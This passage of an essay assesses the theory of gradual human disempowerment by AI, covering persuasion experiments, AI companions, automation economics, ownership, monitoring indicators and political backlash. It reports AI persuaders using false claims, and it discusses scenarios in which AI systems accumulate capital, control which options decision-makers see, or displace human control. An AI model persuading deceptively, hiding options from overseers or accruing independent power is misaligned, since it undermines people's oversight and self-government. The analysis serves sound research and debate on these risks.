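Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to about 4 points. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restrictions cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than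 the coached debaters.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing them: the share of false claims had almost no connection with whether they felt the other party had lied. This matters for the evolutionary argument because when a cultural variant's success doesn't depend on being true, culture loses one of the things that made it useful to people.

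In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. If every weekly conversation added 1.9 points, a person would move across nearly the whole scale in a year, which is hard to believe. But people talk to chatbots many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the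 effect or build on it.

The experiments also involved paid participants reading text from strangers. People may read less attentively when they aren't paid, and a friend may persuade them better than any debater. In every experiment, somebody had told the AI what to argue for, so the results are good evidence of what a government, a political campaign or a company could do with such a system. Those companies include the AI developer, which decides which positions its models will defend. The results are weaker evidence that culture would drift with nobody steering it.

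AI companions come closer to that, because their users seek them out and nobody needs to be promoting an opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from other humans, while a chatbot can supply both at any hour. They give no data on how companions affect people. Hackenburg and colleagues report that people found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, even though it was trying to get money from them.

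*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may just have talked to it more. Four weeks is also much shorter than the years over which people make friends or change their values. The study of people handing personal decisions to Claude has a similar limitation.

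There is some evidence that heavy use of AI companions and isolation go together, and it is plausible that the companions cause the isolation. The idea that a society full of companions would come to hold values that no longer serve it is conjecture, and no study has come close to testing it.

### Would competition keep culture honest?

Media companies compete for people who can check at least some of what they hear against their own lives. A news service that told its readers they were prosperous while they struggled to pay the rent would soon lose them to a rival that took their side. Competition rewards content that holds people's attention, and it does not favour content that deceives them about their own condition. Exposing powerful companies and corrupt ministers has long been a reliable way to sell newspapers.

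Cheap AI might even help here. If one person can produce an excellent documentary for the price of a meal, groups that defend human interests could make something almost as gripping as their opponents' work with a hundredth of the money. Viewers choosing between two equally entertaining programmes would presumably prefer the one that served their interests. The figures from Deezer and Google are consistent with this, since the amount of unwanted material grew enormously without attracting much of an audience.

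Culture could drift away from serving people even if AI systems never fooled the public about it. Sahoo argues that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so a gradual shift would feel like a change in what they wanted. People in the modern West came to see individual freedom as the source of a good life without being tricked into it, though Kulveit and colleagues note that the idea would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to most people in history.

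A woman might start asking a chatbot for advice because her brother is busy. It is patient, remembers everything and never mentions the money she owes him. After two years she prefers the chatbot and calls her brother only at Christmas. She hasn't acquired any false beliefs, and competition between chatbot companies has steadily improved the features she likes, but the chatbot couldn't join her on a picket line if her employer cut her pay.

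Trust can shift in the same way. Someone who checks fifty AI summaries and finds them all correct has a sensible reason to stop checking. If millions of people do the same, whoever controls the summaries gains a great deal of influence without publishing anything untrue.

Under Sahoo's reply, no observation could count against the theory, because unhappiness with AI would show that it harms people and contentment would show that it has captured them. Older generations made similar claims about novels, rock music and television. To tell capture from an ordinary change of taste, researchers would need a sign that doesn't depend on whether people approve of AI. They could check whether people who give up their AI companions for a month want them back afterwards, or whether heavy users can still name someone they would ask for help.

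The claim that people can't recognise the shift also looks too strong at present, because many object to it loudly. In Deezer's 2026 survey, only 17 per cent of people said they trusted AI, slightly fewer than a year before. Yet the share who used it at least once a week had risen 13 points to 49 per cent. So far, people seem to be changing their habits faster than their opinions, which neither side of this argument would quite have predicted.

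Competition for attention also protects people only while their attention is worth money. Advertisers pay to reach people who have money to spend, and subscription services need subscribers who can afford them. In the hypothetical economy where workers' share of spending power fell from 60 per cent to 6, a media company would gain much less from pleasing workers and more from pleasing whoever held the rest.

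## Would markets correct the drift?

Markets reward a media company for losing interest in people with no money. People are therefore safe from being ignored as long as they have something to spend, and there are good economic reasons to think they will. The oldest is comparative advantage, which in Restrepo's model leaves workers with useful work even when machines are better at everything.

### Something to trade

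Suppose a machine and a person can both grow vegetables and draw up designs.

| In one hour | Vegetables | Or designs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 kg | 100 |
| Person | 2 kg | 1 |

The machine is ten times as good as the person at growing vegetables and a hundred times as good at designing, but its hours are limited. To grow one more kilogram of vegetables, it has to give up five designs, while the person gives up only half a design.

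If the person and the machine's owner trade at three designs a kilogram, both gain. The person grows 2 kg, sells one and ends the hour with 1 kg and three designs. Working alone, she would have had 1 kg and half a design. The machine's owner gets a kilogram for three designs instead of five. Both sides still gain from trade as machines improve, as long as machine time is limited and the machine's advantage is bigger in one job than in the other. Humans will therefore probably still have something to sell.

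If a machine grows vegetables ten times as fast as a person, nobody will go on paying the person more than a tenth of the machine's hourly cost. If the machine costs $50 an hour, the limit on the person's pay is $5 an hour, and if the machine's cost falls to $5, the limit falls to 50 cents. Pay can stay above the limit for a while because companies need time to buy and install machines.

Her 50 cents an hour might buy as much food as before. The machine now grows vegetables for 25 cents a kilogram, so an hour's pay still buys the 2 kg she could have grown herself. Restrepo's result that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level rests on much the same reasoning. But she also needs somewhere to live. Suppose her room costs $20 a day because companies want the land for data centres. Eight hours of work used to bring in $40 and now bring in $4, so she can't pay the rent, even though every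 trade she makes still benefits both sides. She can't go back to growing her own food either, because that takes land too.

Lower pay might save jobs, because it gives companies less reason to automate. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) consider what happens if wages fall almost to the cost of AI. Companies stop automating, but the workers who keep their jobs earn little more than the AI would cost. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution".

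Having something to trade also doesn't give people much leverage. In the example, the machine's owner saves two designs, or 72 seconds of machine time, on each kilogram bought from a person, so that is all the owner would lose per kilogram if the person refused to sell.

### Buying from a person

The limit on pay applies only when buyers don't care who does the work. A motorbike can beat any sprinter, but people still pay to watch sprinters race. They may also want a human priest, nanny or singer, however good the machines become. No machine can undercut these workers, because customers are paying partly for a person to do the work.

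The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, makes an optimistic version of this argument in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. It argues that even if AI makes a few people extremely rich and leaves everyone else behind, the rich will have to spend their money on something. The firm says such spending created new service industries and raised median wages in the past.

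This could make a big difference to what workers earn. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, output grew to 1,000 while wages stayed at 60. If buyers spent a fifth of that output on things they wanted only from humans, workers would earn 200 from those things alone. Nobody knows whether buyers would spend a fifth or a fiftieth, because for most services nobody has yet been able to choose a machine that does the job perfectly.

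Buyers would also need to know whether a person made what they were buying. Most listeners in Deezer's blind test couldn't tell AI songs from a human one, so a singer who relies on listeners' preference for humans needs a "human-made" label that they trust. A company that buys steel or software from another company doesn't share that preference, so human-made goods would be a shrinking part of an economy in which automated companies mostly supplied one another.

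Even well-paid work of this kind gives people little leverage. A government has to deal with a strike by power station workers within hours, whereas a strike by singers or nannies only disappoints customers or leaves them to look after their own children. The workers could make a decent living, but they would depend on the tastes of whoever was rich.

### Owning the machines

People who own the machines don't need wages. Greenblatt's objection about loyal AI systems applies here, since shareholders could collect an AI-run company's profits and vote against anything that threatened their control without understanding how the company worked. They could spend the money on art, charity or anything else. Another critic in the same LessWrong discussion asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and could not think of a plausible scenario in which everybody did.

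A defender of the theory replied with a thought experiment in which two teams of people and AI systems compete. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would win and that its humans would lose control. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive.

The answer depends on how much it costs to keep humans in charge. Suppose two teams start with equal wealth. One keeps humans in charge and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 10. The team with humans in charge still has 39 per cent of their combined wealth after 50 years, and 9 per cent after 250. It would be richer than ever and would have had generations to find a better arrangement. A cost of one percentage point is a serious problem only if the stronger team can destroy the weaker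 one or outbid it for something it needs.

### Why owners might lose control

Beren Millidge gives a fuller reply in the LessWrong post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Millidge assumes that humans start out owning all the capital and that everything stays peaceful, but still expects their share to shrink.

One reason is that the most valuable kinds of capital change. Today's owners hold land, buildings and shares in existing companies, while the best returns may come from computing power or from AI systems that nobody has built yet. Buying a little of everything is hard. An index fund, which holds shares in all the companies on a list, mostly covers companies that are already large. In a period of rapid change, much of the growth goes to new companies, some of which need little outside money.

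Owners also struggle to collect all the value their capital creates. A landlord who rents a field to a farmer knows roughly what it will yield and can set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. If a manufacturer wants the same field for a factory, the landlord doesn't know what the factory will earn, so the manufacturer keeps much of the profit and can reinvest it. Millidge thinks independent AI agents could build up their own capital in the same way.

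Even small losses of ownership compound. If incumbents lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they keep 90 per cent of their original share after ten rounds and 37 per cent after a hundred. Millidge thinks incumbents usually keep less than half of the value from new growth. If they lost half their share in every round, they would have 3 per cent left after five.

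The calculation assumes that wealth leaks in only one direction, and it doesn't establish who receives it. When factories overtook farmland, the money went to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its wealth, AI systems would have to own property, or run companies in a way that no person could reverse. A commenter on the post pointed out that the existing system gives AI no property rights.

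Another commenter thought the comparison with the past fails if reliable AI is as cheap and capable as the unreliable kind. It would be as though aristocrats who held some share of the capital also had the same share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making the aristocrats richer. Any wealth one owner lost would go to another owner's AI, and so to another human.

Millidge partly agrees, and sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents with long-term goals of their own when obedient ones are more useful. Such agents would more likely arise by mistake, through malice, or because companies kept granting a little more autonomy. A reader was more concerned, arguing that an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who can't, and that companies will want the same from AI.

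Millidge's most convincing point holds even if AI systems own nothing. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and they care about it more than an investor with a tiny stake in each of a thousand firms. If AI systems manage the companies, this gap widens. Humans could still legally own the companies long after losing any practical way to direct them.

Duvenaud raised a similar worry in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He compared future owners to a "useless head of state" presiding over a machine economy they didn't understand, and doubted that others would keep respecting their property rights. But he admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't collect some small rent forever.

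### What happened to the aristocrats

Millidge and Duvenaud both draw on the history of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the political connections. They were well placed to profit from industrialization because new factories, canals and railways needed a lot of capital, which they already had. But within a century or two they went from running society to being a minor part of it, without a political revolution.

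Commenters disagreed about how badly the aristocrats had done. One objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that people forget the families that didn't survive, and that the British peerage was always tiny. There were only 168 English and 154 Scottish peers in 1707, whereas nobles made up 1 per cent or more of the population in several other European countries. But many continental nobles lost their property through conquest, revolution or land reform, so we can learn little from their fate about the effects of peaceful markets.

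Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Millidge thinks that many of their descendants are no worse off than they would have been without the Industrial Revolution, and that a minor rich person with modern medicine probably lives better than a powerful lord once did. Neither gives figures for a typical landowner. One commenter asked for a pie chart showing what became of all the aristocrats.

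So the case is good evidence that a dominant group of owners can lose its rank, but poor evidence that it loses its wealth, because a group can lose rank while getting richer. If a family's fortune triples while the economy grows fiftyfold, its share of the total falls by 94 per cent.

The aristocrats' loss of power would count as relative disempowerment, and their descendants seem to have coped with it. Most people would call the change progress, because the power went to other humans and eventually to ordinary voters. We therefore can't infer from this history whether losing rank to machines would be a catastrophe. But it does undermine the belief that whoever owns the capital at the start of an economic revolution will still be in charge at the end.

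### Which people own them

Humans could also keep ownership while most people benefit little. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to rise from one generation to the next unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Phil Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

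Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour complemented each other. Each extra hammer was worth less without a worker to use it, while workers became more valuable. So as the rich accumulated capital, wages rose and the return on their capital fell. In an interview on Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell says that full automation would reverse this by making capital a substitute for labour. An extra robot doesn't need a worker to operate it and may take a worker's job.

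Suppose one family has $10 million and reinvests enough of its profits to grow its wealth by 6 per cent a year. Another has $100,000, needs most of its returns for living expenses, and grows its wealth by 1 per cent a year. The first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second and is about 1,100 times as rich after 50 years, even though both have gained and neither has cheated. In an economy that needed workers, the second family could also have earned rising wages over those years.

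Ordinary savers may not be able to buy into the best investments. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a commentary on the essay, notes that fewer companies have gone public since 2021 and that AI investments are increasingly private deals closed to these savers. Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up controlling "all the galaxies".

Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge about whether human owners would keep control, but in both accounts most people lose their economic influence. The shareholder argument is a decent answer to the claim that all humans will lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people whose only valuable asset is their job.

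### Firms need customers

Companies can't sell to people who have no income. Falk and Tsoukalas built their model to test whether this would make companies stop laying off workers before they ruined their own market, and found that companies could see the problem coming and still not stop.

Several identical firms sell to customers who include their own workers. Let *s* be what a firm saves by automating one task, *ℓ* the spending that the firms lose between them when the worker is laid off, and *N* the number of firms. They share the customers equally, so a firm that automates a task gains

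*s* − *ℓ*/*N*

If every firm does the same, each of them gains only *s* − *ℓ*.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same task for 60, so *s* is 40. The laid-off worker recovers a quarter of her pay from a new job or benefits, which leaves her 75 worse off. She used to spend 80 per cent of that money with these firms, so *ℓ* is 60. If there are ten firms, the one that laid her off loses only 6 of the 60 and comes out 34 ahead.

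The other nine have the same incentive. If all ten automate a task, each saves 40 and loses 60, leaving it 20 worse off. A firm that holds back does even worse, because it loses 54 from its rivals' layoffs and saves nothing. Each firm is therefore better off automating whether or not the others do, although all ten would be better off if none did. A monopolist would bear the whole 60 itself, so it would keep its workers. More competition therefore makes the problem worse.

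In practice, some tasks are harder to automate than others. If the cost of fitting AI into the business rises by 0.5 for each percentage point of tasks already automated, the firms stop when that cost reaches 34, with 68 per cent of tasks automated. They would have automated none if they had acted together. The difference is waste, and it hurts owners as well as workers.

Falk and Tsoukalas then tried out the usual remedies.

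| Remedy | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The gap narrows, and it closes if laid-off workers recover all their lost income |
| Universal basic income | People live better, but the gap stays the same |
| Tax on profits | No change, because a tax of 30 per cent still leaves 24 of the 34 gained |
| Shares for workers | The gap narrows, but no firm would offer them voluntarily |
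| Agreement between firms | It works only if every firm joins, and each gains by cheating |
| Tax on each automated task | The gap closes if the tax equals the loss to other firms, here 54 |

Retraining leads firms to automate more, but it narrows the gap between how much they automate and how much would be best for them as a group. If laid-off workers recover three quarters of their pay instead of one quarter, firms automate 76 per cent of tasks instead of 68, while the best level for the group rises from zero to 40 per cent, so the gap falls from 68 points to 36. If workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too slowly, because each would get only a fraction of the new spending it created. Falk and Tsoukalas note that this has sometimes happened in the long run, but that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

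Basic income fails in Falk and Tsoukalas's model because everyone gets the same payment whether or not they have a job. It adds a fixed amount to spending, so laying someone off is just as profitable as before. Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* accepts the underlying trap but calls the treatment of basic income a flawed assumption. Falk and Tsoukalas say their result doesn't apply to every design. In their model, a payment that went only to people who had lost their jobs would work like retraining.

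The abstract of the March 2026 version claims that "only" a tax on automation can solve the problem. This is too strong even within the model, where fully replacing lost income would also solve it. The abstract quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI* makes the weaker claim that such a tax can solve it. Unpopular Front criticises the paper from the left, arguing that if competition forces firms into something this destructive, a tax is a timid response and society should decide together how fast to automate.

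### Would demand really collapse?

Other models and scenarios go further than Falk and Tsoukalas. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a loop in which layoffs reduce spending, lower spending reduces other firms' profits, and those firms then adopt AI faster. As workers' share of income falls, each dollar changes hands less often, unless the government or someone else makes up the difference. A widely shared "thought exercise" by the research firm Citrini, reported by Fortune (2026), describes a similar idea called "ghost GDP", in which output grows without reaching the people who used to earn it.

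Economists have replied mainly to Citrini. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht rejects the claim that such a spiral has no natural brake, arguing that when AI makes goods cheaper to produce, their prices fall and people buy more. He accepts that feedback can sometimes reinforce itself. MacDonell told Finviz that income from AI always goes to someone, who is likely to spend or invest it, and that the Federal Reserve could still cut interest rates if spending weakened.

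These replies also expose weak points in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Prices fall in one version of its model, where AI produces more than a worker would, but Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare in money and concede that this understates what people can buy. *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand* notes that the model has a single sector and identical firms, and initially assumes that owners spend none of their profits in that sector. Falk and Tsoukalas did test higher spending by owners. In the example, this can't close the gap, because even spending all of the 40 they saved wouldn't replace the 60 they lost.

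But the firm also pays 60 to a supplier of AI, and the model leaves out what happens to that money. The supplier spends it on chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and the companies that sell those things gain customers. Falk and Tsoukalas say that a model with several sectors would make the problem look worse, since layoffs in one industry hurt sales in all the others. They may be right, but such a model would also include the spending that theirs leaves out, so the problem could look either better or worse overall.

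The clearest sign of the trap would be mass layoffs alongside falling profits, because automation that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet reached the scale needed to test this, and say they have identified a vulnerability, not a current crisis.

The outcome of this argument may not matter much for people's leverage. If demand collapses, companies will have failed to protect the worker spending they relied on. If it doesn't, prices may have fallen so far that workers can still afford plenty, which would be good for them. Or owners and AI companies may have replaced workers as customers. In that case, there would be no crash or falling profits to alarm anybody, and companies would have learned that they could do without workers' money. MacDonell's reply is reassuring about the economy, but it could hold even if the people spending the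 income aren't the ones who lost their jobs.

### What nobody pays for

Markets are good at discouraging waste. If the AI at the imaginary insurer overpays for burst pipes, the company loses money and has a reason to fix the system or rehire its claims handlers. If the AI treats customers badly and enough of them will pay extra to talk to a person, a rival can make money by employing people. Nobody has to foresee these problems or agree about them, which is an advantage over asking a government to plan how quickly each industry automates.

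None of this happens when the loss costs the company nothing. The claims handlers' ability to strike was never part of what the insurer sold, and the insurer saw it only as a risk. When the handlers go, the accounts show lower wage costs and fewer interruptions. Their lost leverage doesn't appear as a cost, so no manager has a reason to restore it and no rival can profit by offering it.

Customers could in theory pay to preserve human influence over the economy. Suppose an insurer with a million customers offers a policy that costs $20 more a year and keeps human claims handlers employed. Each policy sold does $50 worth of good by helping ordinary people keep some influence over the economy, and that benefit is spread evenly over all million customers. If everyone bought the policy, each customer would pay an extra $20 and get $50 worth of benefit. But a customer who buys it alone pays the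 extra $20 and gets back a small fraction of a cent. She will probably choose the cheaper policy, even if she fully understands the problem and cares about it.

Some kinds of influence have a price. Investors often pay more per share for a stake large enough to control a company, because they expect to use that control. Markets allocate this kind of influence quite efficiently to whoever can afford it.

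## Would people notice, and would governments act?

Companies have no reason to protect influence that nobody can buy, so governments would have to do it. A government can correct a gradual loss of influence only if, at the same time, people notice it, somebody with power wants to stop it, and that person still can. Such a loss is easiest to see once it is well advanced, which is also when it is hardest to reverse.

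### What anyone is measuring

Kulveit and colleagues list indicators that could reveal the drift in the economy, culture and the state. They think the labour share is too blunt by itself, because it counts AI together with every other kind of capital. They would also measure AI's share of national output and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

| Proposed indicator | What exists in 2026 |
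|---|---|
| Labour share of income | Official quarterly figures in the United States |
| AI's share of national output | Nothing official, because national accounts don't separate AI from other capital |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Anthropic's index of its own research work, which is self-reported |
| Share of widely seen content made by AI | Several estimates, which can differ by a factor of three |
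| How many people have close relationships with AI, and how deep they are | A few studies of particular chatbots |
| AI's power to persuade | Experiments, mostly on single conversations |
| AI's role in writing laws, judging cases and policing | No regular figures |
| Whether votes and protests still change what governments do | No agreed measure |

The best figures were already being collected for other purposes, and the worst are in the last two rows, which come closest to measuring influence. Kulveit and colleagues also don't specify what levels would be dangerous. A labour share of 52.8 per cent may be a reason to act or to keep watching, and nobody has worked out how a government would tell which.

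In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux proposes tracking some simpler measures: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These measures are more useful together than separately. Suppose overrides at the imaginary insurer fall from 3 per cent to almost none. The system has probably improved if the handlers still spend ten minutes on each claim, but if they now spend only twenty seconds, they have probably stopped reading.

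Even these numbers might not reveal what Boudreaux considers the subtlest danger, which he calls agenda control: AI systems might choose which options a group sees. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled this along with two other ways people could lose control of decisions, in which AI systems might replace the people who decide or join them as members of the group. A minister who rejects four of the five plans she receives every week has a healthy override rate, but she never learns about a sixth plan that the system left out. To detect the omission, someone would have to draw up a list of options without the AI and compare the two lists.

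### What people already see

Americans are worried about AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most supporters of each party agreed on both points.

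People also expect AI to take jobs. WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* reports a Pew survey in which 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. But in a Gallup survey, 27 per cent of workers worried that technology would soon make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. The answers don't contradict each other, because the questions cover different periods. Most people seem to expect job losses to come later or happen to somebody else. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults are becoming more concerned.

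None of these questions is about leverage. Someone who wants AI under human control may be thinking of a rebellious machine. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody. He was also afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, though he was describing how he felt, not how much an employer or government needed him.

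Journalists have begun to cover gradual disempowerment by name. In October 2026, CBS News described it as a scenario its readers had never heard of. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks what robots can do, told CBS that people talk about rogue AI hacking into data centres, but not about AI taking over by doing the job people gave it. He ranks gradual disempowerment alongside engineered pandemics and destructive cyberattacks.

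Worry may also be an unreliable sign of this problem. Boudreaux thinks a loss of control could feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to be getting easier. Concern could then fall in the polls while the loss continued.

### Do urgent problems crowd out slow ones?

Officials can know about a problem for years without doing much about it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting invisible structural risks, is the main way people would lose control of government once AGI exists. The paper describes three mechanisms.

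If AI systems choose which news and reports reach officials based on how strongly people react, a factory closure will always get more attention than a labour share that falls by half a point a year. Officials might know that the slow decline does more harm and still spend their money on responding to the closure, because voters reward them for it.

The second mechanism is a loss of staff and skill. A labour ministry might have five analysts who study long-term risks. If it reassigned some of them in each crisis, and one never came back each time, two crises a year would empty the team in two and a half years, even if no minister cut its budget. A new team would then have to compete for money with the next emergency and with AI systems that already do some of the work.

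In the third mechanism, people write their values into the AI systems that allocate public money, and later change their minds. By 2050 the systems might still be applying the priorities of 2026, with few people left who know how to challenge them. That makes it easier for urgent problems to dominate again, so the mechanisms reinforce each other.

Sahoo simulated this, and in the simulation people's capacity to govern fell past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With safeguards such as a register in which people can contest AI decisions, it took 25 to 35 years. These numbers come from equations, not from observing any government. The timelines, and even the existence of a point of no return, depend on the assumption that the three mechanisms strongly reinforce each other.

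*The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that an OpenAI employee gave at Harvard, opens with AI systems' recent discovery of security flaws in the internet's core software, which some people were calling "Black October". The lecturer expected another urgent matter the next month, and thought governments would make much of their AI policy amid such distractions. Repairing those flaws is infrastructure hardening. If it takes up the attention of everyone who works on AI policy, hardening might slightly raise the risk of gradual displacement, which doesn't run through any endpoint, while lowering the risks that do.

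Governments have a mixed record on slow harms. Economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor estimate that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses came slowly and fell heavily on particular towns. Federal help for the workers stayed modest, and Washington imposed large tariffs only in 2018, long after most of the jobs had gone. Smoking also did its harm slowly and had a rich industry behind it, but American governments and doctors cut the adult smoking rate from about 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in the 2020s. That took more than half a century, and it worked because smokers kept the right to vote throughout.

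### Jedlička's missing feedback

Jedlička, who objected that nothing in Kulveit and colleagues' account slows the drift, blames the omission on technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Sociologists and historians who have studied many earlier inventions usually find that people argued about them, reshaped them and sometimes smashed them.

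Jedlička first argues that public reaction to AI will depend on what people think it is doing, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. People who blame AI for layoffs will be angry at it even if the real cause was bad management. A backlash might therefore come before most of the harm does. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a point at which people's response to the AI they expect becomes powerful enough to change the AI that companies build.

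People then organise around their interpretation of what is happening. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in recent hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data, and the demands of Hollywood writers in 2023. Many of the workers at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines two hostile camps forming, one of people who depend on the AI industry for their living and one of people it has displaced.

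Countries will also react differently. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over what companies may deploy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is global and permanent, but Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different forms. Individuals will differ too, as some will grow attached to AI companions while others will feel that a machine is limiting their freedom and push back.

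Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. Their main answer to revolt is that governments could use AI surveillance and automated forces to prevent it. Jedlička is right that this leaves out the long period before governments have either, when most of the arguing would happen.

But he shows that people would fight, not that they would win. He concedes that the Luddites often had little lasting effect, that a government which crushes an upheaval may come out stronger, and that earlier societies' escapes don't guarantee another. He also accepts that displacement could stay gradual for a long time before any sudden revolt. If the revolt came after people had lost their leverage, it would make the process less gradual without changing the outcome.

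Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios needed scripts and had nobody else to write them. A studio that could produce good scripts without them would have had much less reason to settle. Resistance like this can slow displacement, but its timing matters because it depends on the economic leverage that the theory expects people to lose.

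### Could a politician win by opposing it?

Elections are probably the simplest reason to expect a correction. If AI is visibly making life worse for most people, some ambitious politician should promise to stop it and win their votes. This doesn't require voters to go on strike or anyone to have unusual foresight.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 partly tested whether people would notice and governments would act. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate, which lets them open investigations, block the president's nominees and bargain over spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes candidates in Ohio and Texas who campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in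 Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race there.

Local results were even more lopsided. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 ballot contests involving data centres (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it.

The midterm results are limited evidence that voters turned against AI. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calculates that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. But Republicans in general were more favourable to data centres, and the country was turning against Republicans for many reasons. Showing that these candidates lost because of AI would require comparing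 them with Republicans in equally close races who were sceptical of AI. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some measures only required an approval or changed a zoning rule.

A data centre is also unusually easy to oppose, because it has a known location and neighbours who worry about their electricity bills and water. But blocking it doesn't stop an insurer in the same town from replacing its claims handlers with software that runs on computers in another state.

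But the anger seems to be about more than buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry because the world seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control, not because of any one thing AI had done. Asked what policymakers could do about jobs, he said they didn't yet have a robust set of answers. He mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs caused by AI, but admitted it would be hard to tell which layoffs AI had caused. A politician can win an election by sharing voters' frustration without having any legislation to propose.

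Popular support doesn't guarantee a law. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average Americans' wishes had little independent effect on the outcome after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests. Critics reply that the middle class and the rich usually want the same thing, so ordinary people get their way more often than this suggests. On AI, though, the middle class and the rich may want different things. Industry spending failed to win several races in 2026, but Miller and colleagues note that both the group opposing strict regulation and its rival had backed candidates who won.

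### Will states still listen?

Even if a candidate wins on a promise to slow AI down, such elections may not continue to matter, according to the rentier-state argument. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit told CBS News that a country run mostly by AI might resemble today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most of their citizens' taxes or votes.

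The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known test of this idea in 2001. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. The pattern was similar for exporters of other minerals, but not for exporters of farm products. Ross suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people make fewer demands. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. And they can grow rich without most people moving into the educated, specialised jobs that make a population harder to rule by force.

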